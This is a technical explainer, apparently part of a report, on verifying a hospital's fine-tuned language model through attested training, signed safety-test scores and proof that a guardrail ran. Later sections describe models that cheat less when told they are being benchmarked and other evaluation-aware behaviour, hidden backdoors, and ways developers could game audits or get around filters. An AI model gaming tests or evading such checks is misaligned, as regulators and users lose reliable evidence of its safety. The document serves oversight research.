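| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | 168.2 min | 170.5 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 min | 13.5 min | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session with Llama-3.1-8B, 50 prompts | 3.8 min | 4.3 min | 12.8% |
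| Preprocessing part of a book collection | 3.9 min | 6.3 min | 60% |
| Computing statistics on the full collection | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues express overhead as a share of total time, which gives lower percentages. They report under 11% for common operations, although by this measure the overhead is 11.2% for the knowledge test and 11.4% for the chat session. The overheads in the last two rows become 38% and 43%. For Phi-4-Mini they report 2.27%, which doesn't match their own run times.

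The differences are large because hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds regardless of how long the job itself takes. Fine-tuning takes 197 to 376 milliseconds per record, so hashing adds little, but preprocessing takes only about 4 milliseconds, so hashing adds proportionally much more. An owner can do this dataset work once and reuse the evidence.

Small datasets avoid most of the overhead. The 52,000 pairs took up less than 0.1 gigabytes, so the researchers could also load them all into protected memory and hash them once in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning then took at most 0.2% longer. The hospital's discharge letters would probably fit too.

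### What the security proof covers

The PAL\*M paper checked its protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that looks for any sequence of messages that would break a stated security goal. The assumed attacker controls the network, the disk and the software that manages the virtual machine. Tamarin confirmed that this attacker cannot learn the signing keys, forge accepted evidence or make the evidence describe inputs or outputs other than the operation's own. The result held for datasets in memory and on disk, and for public and private outputs.

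Tamarin checked a model of the protocol, not the prototype's code. The model treats the virtual machine and the graphics processor as one trusted unit, so an error in the training software inside that unit could go unnoticed. The researchers also exclude physical attacks, such as putting a device between the processor and its memory, although the hospital keeps the server in its own building.

### What the hospital's regulator would learn

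With valid evidence, the regulator would know that the hospital had applied LoRA to the developer's published model, and it would have the hashes of the dataset and the fine-tuned model. As with Atlas, it couldn't tell from these hashes whether the letters were harmless or whether the model still refused harmful requests.

The regulator could learn more by judging the data. A trusted examiner might read the letters at the hospital and confirm their hash. The hospital could also run an approved filter inside PAL\*M, which would attest that the filter had produced the training set. If the hospital used a public dataset, the regulator could repeat the edit and test the result.

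Cao and colleagues found that harmless data can also weaken refusals, so even a full inspection of the letters would not show whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The regulator would also need a safety test of the finished model, which PAL\*M can attest by tying the score to the model's hash.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

PAL\*M's evidence is only as reliable as Intel's and Nvidia's hardware. A zero-knowledge proof is an alternative that needs no trusted hardware. It lets the hospital show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it.

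*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA. The hospital first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its private numbers without disclosing them. For each training step, it then proves that it correctly calculated the model's output, the adjustments to the adapter and the updated adapter.

Most of these calculations are matrix multiplications. The proof turns each one into a claim about polynomials and tests the claim at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. Liao and colleagues choose the points from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. For functions that don't reduce to multiplication and addition, the hospital instead proves that its values appear in a public table of correct answers.

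Checking a proof took less than 4 seconds. Producing a proof for a single training example took from 122 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for an OPT model with 13 billion, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Using the lower figure for each step, one pass through the 52,000 examples in the PAL\*M test would take about 167 days on the single graphics processor that Liao and colleagues used. PAL\*M fine-tuned a larger Llama model on that dataset in under four and a half hours. Processing examples in batches might reduce the difference, but the process would have to become several hundred times faster to match PAL\*M.

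*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes adding rules about the data to such a proof. A hospital could prove that every training example came from a committed dataset and that no category exceeded its quota, without revealing the examples. For instance, the regulator, which isn't allowed to read the letters, could still check that toxic text stayed within a quota. However, the proof relies on the labels attached to the examples, so someone trustworthy would have to label them.

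*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by leaving the training out of the proof. It proves how the finished model scores on prompts that an auditor chooses. The hospital would commit to its weights before the regulator picked the prompts, so it couldn't tailor the model to the test. Proofs of the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took less than half a second.

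The score can measure how likely the model is to give a particular refusal. This is closer to what the regulator wants to know than a record of the training, although a model might still answer harmfully in words the test doesn't cover. The proof also describes a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, but the hospital might run a different version.

### Checking a sample of the training

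An auditor can save work by checking only parts of a training run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to check that the company did the work. The company trains the model on ordinary GPUs, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a CPU later recomputes selected parts of the run.

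AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few training steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer chooses some blocks, and the TEE repeats their calculations from the saved inputs and compares the results with the saved outputs. The company can't prepare for the check because it has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will choose.

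The chance of detecting cheating depends heavily on how much of the run the cheating affects, as with AttestLLM's random checks of layers. The table gives the researchers' figures for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 training examples, with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

| What the company did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
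| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

In the last row, the company makes its change in a single block, so the chance of finding the change equals the share of blocks the customer checks. The customer can be certain of finding it only by checking every block.

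AFTUNE lengthened training by 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B and by 11% to 28% for Qwen3-14B, depending on block size. It also stored 131 to 304 gigabytes of data for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, a run with 52,000 examples on the Llama model would need at least 3 terabytes of storage. Each block took 21 to 122 seconds to check, but several TEEs can check different blocks at the same time.

The repeated calculations rarely match the originals exactly, because different processors round numbers differently. AFTUNE accepts small differences, which could let a cheating company hide a change. For training, Jin and colleagues found that harmful changes to the weights were far larger than rounding errors. For checking a model's answers, they recommend 32-bit numbers because rounding errors at 16 bits were too large.

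AFTUNE's customer knows what the training data contains because it supplies the data, but the hospital's regulator does not. The regulator could use AFTUNE to check that the hospital had trained on a dataset with a declared hash, but this would not help it judge the letters any better than PAL\*M would.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does without a TEE by giving the auditor the saved training states and the data. The auditor repeats selected steps on its own machine, using software settings that make the results reproducible bit for bit. The method prioritises steps with unusual changes in the model's error or weights. In two tests with altered learning rates, this reduced audit time by 49% and 67% compared with random selection. In a test with skipped steps, it increased audit time by 38% because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. A regulator with the legal right to read patients'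 letters could use this method and also judge the data.

### Attesting what produced an answer

A TEE protects the software inside it from outsiders, but that software can still have flaws. An attacker who exploits one might change the weights after PAL\*M has hashed them. The signed evidence would still look correct, because it contains the earlier hash.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EVOLVE, which tracks which code produced an output. Before deployment, a modified compiler changes the program so that a small monitor checks most memory writes and any jump to an address computed at run time. The monitor allows only the operation the user requested to write the output. It also protects the stored input and its own records.

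The monitor keeps four flags, which show whether the operation started and finished and whether any forbidden write or jump occurred. The hardware signs the flags together with the input and output, and a verifier accepts the answer only if all four flags are correct. Machine-checked proofs verify the monitor's basic checks, such as whether an address lies in a protected area, but not the whole monitor.

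EVOLVE was tested on programs that choose between a small and a large model, where an attacker might secretly send requests to the weaker one. With EVOLVE, an average request took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The largest model tested took up about 29 megabytes, less than a hundredth the size of the hospital's model at 4 bits per weight. EVOLVE doesn't yet support language models or graphics processors, and the tests covered only answering requests, not fine-tuning. It is intended as an addition to PAL\*M, which could attest how the hospital made its model, while EVOLVE attested that this model had produced a particular answer.

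### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method checks and what the regulator would have to rely on.

| Method | What it checks | Reported cost | What the regulator relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL\*M | The whole edit | 1.4% to 2.1% more time for LoRA with data on disk | Intel's and Nvidia's hardware |
| zkLoRA | Every training step | 278 to 803 seconds per example | Cryptography |
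| AFTUNE | A sample of the training | 11% to 36% more time on two language models, plus storage | A TEE on a main processor |
| ReplayAudit | A sample of the training | Time to repeat the chosen steps | Its own recalculation and access to the data |
| EVOLVE | One run of a model | 1.07 to 2.13 times as long on average | Intel's hardware and the monitor |

Among the methods that keep the letters private, only zero-knowledge proofs are no easier for the hospital to fake when the server is in its own building, but they are far too slow for a normal fine-tuning run. PAL\*M is fast enough, and the hospital could avoid the problem of physical access by renting a machine from Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, which both offer graphics processors with the necessary protections. The letters would then leave the building, and the hospital and its regulator would have to trust the cloud company not to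 tamper with the hardware.

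## Attaching a safety test result to a model

Even if the hospital documents its fine-tuning well, the regulator still needs to know how the finished model behaves. The hospital could run a safety test and report the score, but the regulator would have to trust the hospital to have tested the right model and copied the result correctly. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE, so that the hardware signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test. PAL\*M can attest a test in a similar way, but Attestable Audits also gives users proof that the answer they received came from the tested model.

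### Three protocols

In each protocol, the TEE first starts from a published software image and generates a new pair of keys. It then signs a statement containing the public key and the hash of the image. Anyone sending it private files first checks this statement, then encrypts the files so that only this TEE can read them.

The Prepare protocol records a change to a model. The hospital sends the original weights to the TEE, which quantises them, hashes both versions and returns the smaller one in encrypted form. It then publishes the two hashes in a public log:

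entry 1 = signed [ H(original model), H(changed model) ]

Next comes the audit. The hospital uploads the changed model, and the auditor uploads the test prompts with the code that scores the answers. Neither can see the other's files. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps the model and the auditor's code from interfering with the measurements. Only one overall score, R, comes out:

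entry 2 = signed [ H(changed model), H(test code and prompts), R ]

The paper's pseudocode leaves R out of the data that the hardware signs, although the text says the attestation covers it. A real system would have to include R, because otherwise someone could publish a false score next to a valid signature.

The Inference protocol serves the model to users. A new TEE downloads the log entries and includes them in its opening statement. It receives the model, hashes it, and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the log. A doctor can then send an encrypted prompt and receive an answer with its own proof:

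reply = signed [ H(model), prompt, answer, R ]

Unlike a score on paper, this links the test to the model now running. If a technician installed last month's version by mistake, the TEE would not serve it. A doctor who received a harmful answer could give the signed reply to the regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly prove after an accident that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

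Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the TEE. The hospital could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader of the log could rely on the result from a maker they trust. But this would put the weights and prompts at greater risk, since a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose them.

### A new audit for every edit

The score in the log belongs to a single hash. If the hospital trains its model for one more step, quantises it or merges an adapter into the weights, the new file has a new hash and no score. If the adapter stays in a separate file, the TEE has to hash that file too.

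Schnabl and colleagues note that the preparation step could also cover fine-tuning. The log would then show which original the hospital's model came from, but the original's score would be weak evidence of the edited model's safety. The prototype uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stopped refusing many requests it had previously refused when Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data.

The researchers do allow one version's score to stand for another's when the versions differ in quantisation. A provider could audit the quantised model and serve the full one, with the log entry as evidence that the audit is a valid approximation. They tested the same model at three levels of precision and found toxic answers to 10 of 500 prompts at 2 bits (2.0%), 12 at 4 bits (2.4%) and 11 at 8 bits (2.2%). With 12 toxic answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%, so the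 test could have missed a substantial difference. A cautious regulator would ask for an audit of the exact version that the hospital serves.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs in Amazon's cloud, which limited it to CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues quantised the Llama model to 4 bits and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, XSum tests document summarisation, and ToxicChat contains user messages, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers repeated the tests without an enclave, first on the same number of CPU cores and then on a machine with the same hourly price. They also ran the model on a GPU at 16 bits.

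| Measure | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary, XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers, ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

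The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token as the four-core machine without one, and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, which was 110 times as fast. The four-core machine without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor ($2.61 against $0.12), a ratio the paper's conclusion mistakenly gives for the prototype.

Most of the cost therefore came from the lack of a graphics processor. With the same four cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost twice as much because the researchers had to rent a larger machine, part of which the enclave could not use.

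Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a suitable graphics processor to have an overhead as low as fivefold. Overheads measured later were much lower. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 processed 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second with its protections on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard configurations. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recommends measuring each model separately instead of assuming a fixed percentage.

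The size limit has also eased. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described protected computing as restricted to one graphics processor at a time. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid reported a loss of about 3% when eight B200s served one model together. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight could hold even GLM-5.3 at 16 bits per weight.

### Keeping the prompts secret

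If the hospital knew the test prompts, it could train its model to refuse only those. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test in which the model's owner never saw the prompts and the evaluators never saw the weights. Google supplied its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on an H100 in Google's cloud, using unused prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

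Each side also brought code it might want to hide from the other. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. Rewriting Google's software to meet this rule would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, although Google owned the model under test. The hospital's regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing a cloud company with no stake in the result.

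Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. The hospital would face most of this work at its first audit, because it could reuse the agreement and test code when only the weights changed.

Secret prompts make the score harder for others to interpret. A doctor who looks at the log sees the hash of a test they can't read, so R is meaningful to them only if they trust whoever chose the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test in advance.

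### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the hospital's model passes a test of 500 harmful requests without one harmful answer. If its true failure rate on such requests is p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

The chance of passing is 5% when the failure rate, p, is about 0.6%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. At 0.6%, however, the model would still give about 60 harmful answers to 10,000 such requests.

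Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many prompts. The table combines this calculation with the prototype's speeds and prices. It assumes the model processes 256 tokens per prompt, the longest answer allowed in the toxicity test.

| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts needed, with no failures | In the enclave | On the unprotected graphics processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
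| Above 0.6% | 500 | 19 hours, $7 | 11 minutes, $0.15 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.8 days, $44 | 63 minutes, $0.92 |
| Above 0.01% | 29,956 | 48 days, $445 | 10.5 hours, $9.20 |

A hospital that retrained its model every month could easily pay to run the largest of these tests on a graphics processor, even though a TEE would slow the test slightly. Writing 30,000 different prompts, and replacing them once they leaked, would be much more work.

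The prompts also have to be independent. If an auditor writes 50 requests and rephrases each one ten times, the model may treat all ten versions alike. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 50 prompts, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

Even 500 independent prompts support a conclusion only about requests of the same kind. Attempts to get around safeguards make up just 1.78% of ToxicChat, or about nine prompts in a sample of 500, so a model could do well on that test even if a persistent user could get around its safeguards. Schnabl and colleagues also scored answers with a small classifier that detects toxic language, and it might pass a polite answer that explained how to hurt someone.

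A hospital could also improve its chances by submitting many versions and showing only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has an 8% chance of passing 500 prompts without a failure. If the hospital submitted 27 versions with that failure rate, and each was tested on new prompts, there would be a 90% chance that at least one passed. The regulator would detect this by counting the attempts in the public log, provided that the log recorded all of them.

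### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Testing with more prompts doesn't help if someone has deliberately hidden the failure. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could secretly make the model approve any application if the applicant changes a few small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and sell applicants the instructions.

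The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. Someone who can only query the model, such as an auditor sending prompts, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean version.

For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. They also showed that some backdoors survive further training, so in principle the hospital could inherit one from the original model. These proofs concern classifiers and show that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has planted one in a medical language model.

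*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a limit on a common type of backdoor, planted only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with the weights and a similar number of examples can learn it too. Consistent with the proof, experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights found that the attacker and defender both succeeded when the trigger was learnable and both failed when it was too hard to learn.

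This helps an investigator who has already collected prompts that set off the backdoor, but not a regulator conducting a routine audit, who has none. Kaneko's proof also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers, and people who edit a model on their own machine control both the weights and the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself, including the source of its random numbers. The hospital could fine-tune its model in a TEE with random numbers supplied by the regulator. This would protect against a backdoor planted through the random numbers during fine-tuning, but not against one already in the original model.

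### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, even if no one planted a trigger. Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, where readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

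In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a few days and calls it very tentative.

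Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). All six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed its score substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. An attested score might therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use.

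Those models are closed or much larger than the hospital's. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese open-weight models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 smaller open-weight models, including the hospital's, could tell if conversations came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.64, compared with 0.82 for people. Its score fell to 0.49 when the researchers varied the format of the prompts independently of their purpose, which suggests that it had mostly been recognising the usual layout of a test.

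The wording of a prompt can still affect the score of a model that recognises tests poorly. Nayan and colleagues found that the average rate of compliance with harmful requests across 35 models fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer. An auditor would get a more realistic result by writing prompts that look like a doctor's ordinary messages and don't mention a test.

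An examiner with permission to read the signed replies from the Inference protocol could also grade a sample of the answers that doctors actually received. The hospital couldn't forge these replies, but it could leave out the bad ones unless the examiner chose the sample. Checks on models in use may become less reliable for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of models before release, several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

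### Is an imperfect test worth attesting?

The test has these weaknesses with or without attestation. If the hospital ran it privately and sent the regulator a letter with the score, the test would have the same number of prompts and could miss the same backdoor. The letter could also contain an invented score or describe a different model, so attestation makes even an imperfect test better evidence.

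A small test is also enough to detect the problem the regulator has most reason to expect, an ordinary loss of refusals. Cao and colleagues found that after LoRA training on instruction-following data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with at least 34% of harmful requests in every measurement. A model with a 34% compliance rate would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of refusing all of 20 independent harmful requests. The test would therefore reveal this problem within minutes, though rare failures and hidden triggers need stronger evidence.

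The main risk is that people read too much into a signed score. A hospital might advertise its model as "audited", and doctors might then check its answers less carefully. To discourage this, the log could include the number and kind of prompts next to R, along with the highest failure rate consistent with the result. An entry such as "No harmful answers to 500 requests of this kind, so a true failure rate of up to 0.6% remains possible" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "passed".

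## Proving that a guardrail ran

The hospital needs a new safety test after every edit to its model, but a guardrail outside the weights, like Apple's filters for custom adapters, can stay the same when the model changes. The hospital could put a public filter in front of its discharge-letter model and keep using the same filter after each retraining. But a technician could switch the filter off to save time, and the regulator would have no way of noticing.

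*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy designed for AI agents that companies offer as online services. Sahara AI's project page of the same title illustrates the problem with a fictional investment assistant that its developer advertises as fact-checked. The developer has turned off the fact checker and told the model to recommend the company's own stock, but customers see only the advertisement and the answers.

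### A measured filter around an unmeasured model

The system works as follows.

1. The developer starts a public wrapper program inside a TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and the hardware hashes it as it loads. The result is m.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The TEE does not measure this part, and users never see it.
3. A user sends a question. The wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the guardrail to the question, to any use of tools and to the answer.
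4. The TEE signs a statement that links the answer to the wrapper:

   statement = signed [ m, H(question, answer) ]

5. The user checks the signature, compares m with the expected hash of the wrapper, and hashes the question and answer to confirm that they match.

Anyone can compute the hash of a public filter program from its source code, unlike the hash of the hospital's edited model, so the regulator can supply its own reference value.

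The next table compares this proof with an attested test of the model alone.

| Event | Attested test score | Proof that the filter ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital retrains or quantises its model | Needs a new test | Still valid |
| Hospital adds an adapter | Needs a new test | Still valid |
| Hospital changes the filter's settings | Still valid | Fails |
| Hospital installs a new version of the filter | Still valid | Valid once the regulator accepts the new hash |

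The proof remains valid after the model is edited because the proof contains no information about it. If the hospital replaced its model with one that never refuses, m would stay the same.

Loading something unmeasured into a TEE is also risky, because an agent that can run commands there might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the private part to text instructions that cannot execute. Edited weights are fairly safe in this respect if the hospital stores them in a format that holds only numbers and gives the model no tools for running commands inside the TEE.

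### The prototype

The researchers built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model, and ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims against web searches.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and requests an attested answer. The agent advises against it and adds a summary saying that the TEE has verified the reply. The summary proves nothing, since a language model can write that whether or not it is true. To get proof, the user has to request the signed document, which the wrapper inserts without involving the model.

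In the published conversation, the visible reply begins "No. You should not put the entire", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The agent seems to have attested a paraphrase. Both texts went through the filter, because the wrapper handles everything the model writes, but a user who hashed the visible reply would find that the hash didn't match the attestation.

The demonstration also signed only the answer, so a dishonest operator could take a signed "Yes, that dose is safe" about paracetamol and present it as the reply to a question about morphine. The demonstration produced proofs only when the user asked or the agent offered. The hospital's regulator would want the full design, which signs the question too and produces a new statement every time.

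Both language models ran on other companies' servers, so m covered the code that called Llama Guard 3 but not the filter's weights. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the right server, but users have to trust the company that operates it to run the right model. The hospital, which keeps patients' letters in the building, would have to run the filter locally and hash its weights as they load. Llama Guard 3 is as large as the hospital's own model, so running both would take about twice the memory.

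### Tampering, delay and cost

To test the checks, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. Any correct use of hashes and signatures would give this result, so the trials mainly confirm that the team put the parts together properly. The researchers did not try to make the filter misclassify content or attack the TEE, and they trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

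| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Answering a ToxicChat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Answering a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Signing took another 0.1 seconds, and checking the signature took 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the two ToxicChat rows; all four rows average 30%. Individual response times varied widely, so these percentages are rough. The delay comes from encryption and from routing network traffic out of the TEE. A hospital that ran both models locally would avoid much of that traffic.

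The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run the agent without a TEE. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 compared with $7.50. The enclave must keep its entire software environment in memory, which requires a larger machine. Neither machine ran a language model itself, so the ratio doesn't apply to the hospital, whose server already has to hold one.

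### What the filter missed

The researchers also measured how accurately Llama Guard 3 classified ToxicChat messages. It flagged 54% of the unsafe messages (its recall), and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe (its precision). It recognised 89% of the safe messages as safe.

Suppose the filter receives 100 unsafe items, flags 54 and lets 46 through. At a precision of 0.59, it flags about 92 items in total, so about 38 of those are safe. If those 38 are 11% of all the safe items, the filter received around 341 safe items.

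| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe items | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Safe items | 38 | 303 | 341 |
| Total | 92 | 349 | 441 |

All 441 items could carry a valid proof that the filter had processed them, including the 46 unsafe ones that it let through.

Unsafe requests are probably much rarer in a hospital. If they made up 1% of 10,000 messages and the filter had the same error rates, it would flag 54 unsafe messages and about 1,090 safe ones, and doctors would soon ask for a more lenient filter.

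A filter's misses matter more if editing has weakened the model's own refusals. Suppose the hospital's model complied with 34% of harmful requests, as one of Cao and colleagues' edited Llama models did. If the filter stopped 54% of those answers, the system would still answer about 16% of the requests.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because ToxicChat is hard for Llama Guard 3. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing filter, compares models by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Llama Guard 3 scored 53.8 on ToxicChat prompts, its lowest result on six test sets, and 99.5 on its best. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, scored 51.3 on ToxicChat. Two versions of the Chinese filter Qwen3Guard had the highest ToxicChat score, 82.8, on their loose setting, but the larger version scored only 68.9 on its strict setting. A regulator therefore has to approve a filter's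 settings as well as its name, and m covers both.

Fixed rules can be more dependable than a filter that must judge language. For example, a program can refuse to send a discharge letter until a doctor has confirmed it. If the program is correct, proof that it ran is nearly proof that it worked. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that such rules could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, mostly through simple checks. But the benchmarks cover few fields, and a language model wrote the medical policy. No fixed rule can determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous, so the hospital would still need a filter for the text.

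### Not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety. They note that the guardrail can make mistakes and that developers can deliberately get around it. The guardrail has to be public so that users can check its hash, but this also lets a dishonest developer study it. For example, a financial news agent could mislead its readers and still attach a valid proof to every answer.

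*Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, by Sahara AI, where most of the researchers work, argues that the proof still rules out the easiest deceptions: skipping the filter, replacing it with a weaker one, or claiming one that doesn't exist. It adds that researchers can find and fix weaknesses faster when a filter is public. That may be true over months, but a developer who controls the model can test it against a private copy of the filter as often as they like. Error rates from ordinary test messages understate the risk from such a developer. They are a better guide for the hospital, which has lost some of its model's refusals by accident and isn't trying to evade the filter.

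The researchers propose that users demand proof that a filter ran, and that the filter be one experts consider best practice. Most users can't judge a filter from its code, so the researchers expect a community to agree on such filters through research, shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break them. With that agreement, the hospital's regulator could publish a short list of acceptable hashes and remove old versions as better ones appeared. Someone has to keep the list current, because a proof from an outdated filter still has a valid signature. If everyone adopted the same filter, they would also share its weaknesses.

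### When a demand for proof has force

The hospital has to satisfy a regulator, but someone who runs a model on their own laptop can start it without the wrapper. They then have no proof that the guardrail ran, which matters to them only if someone else requires that proof before giving them something they want.

In *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the digital-rights group EFF, Schoen (2003) explained how such a refusal could work on personal computers. Owners can still change their software, but attestation lets other computers refuse to deal with them if they do. At the time, some banks required Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's, which attestation would have prevented. Schoen feared that any company with enough market power could use attestation to dictate what software people run.

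If an app always passes its model's answers through a built-in filter, evidence that the app is unmodified is indirect evidence that the filter ran. This is weaker than a signed statement for each answer, but it requires no new hardware. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a service that tells an app's server whether a request comes from an unmodified app on a certified Android device, so the server can allow, limit or deny the request. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) covers a similar service, now also available on Macs, and advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone.

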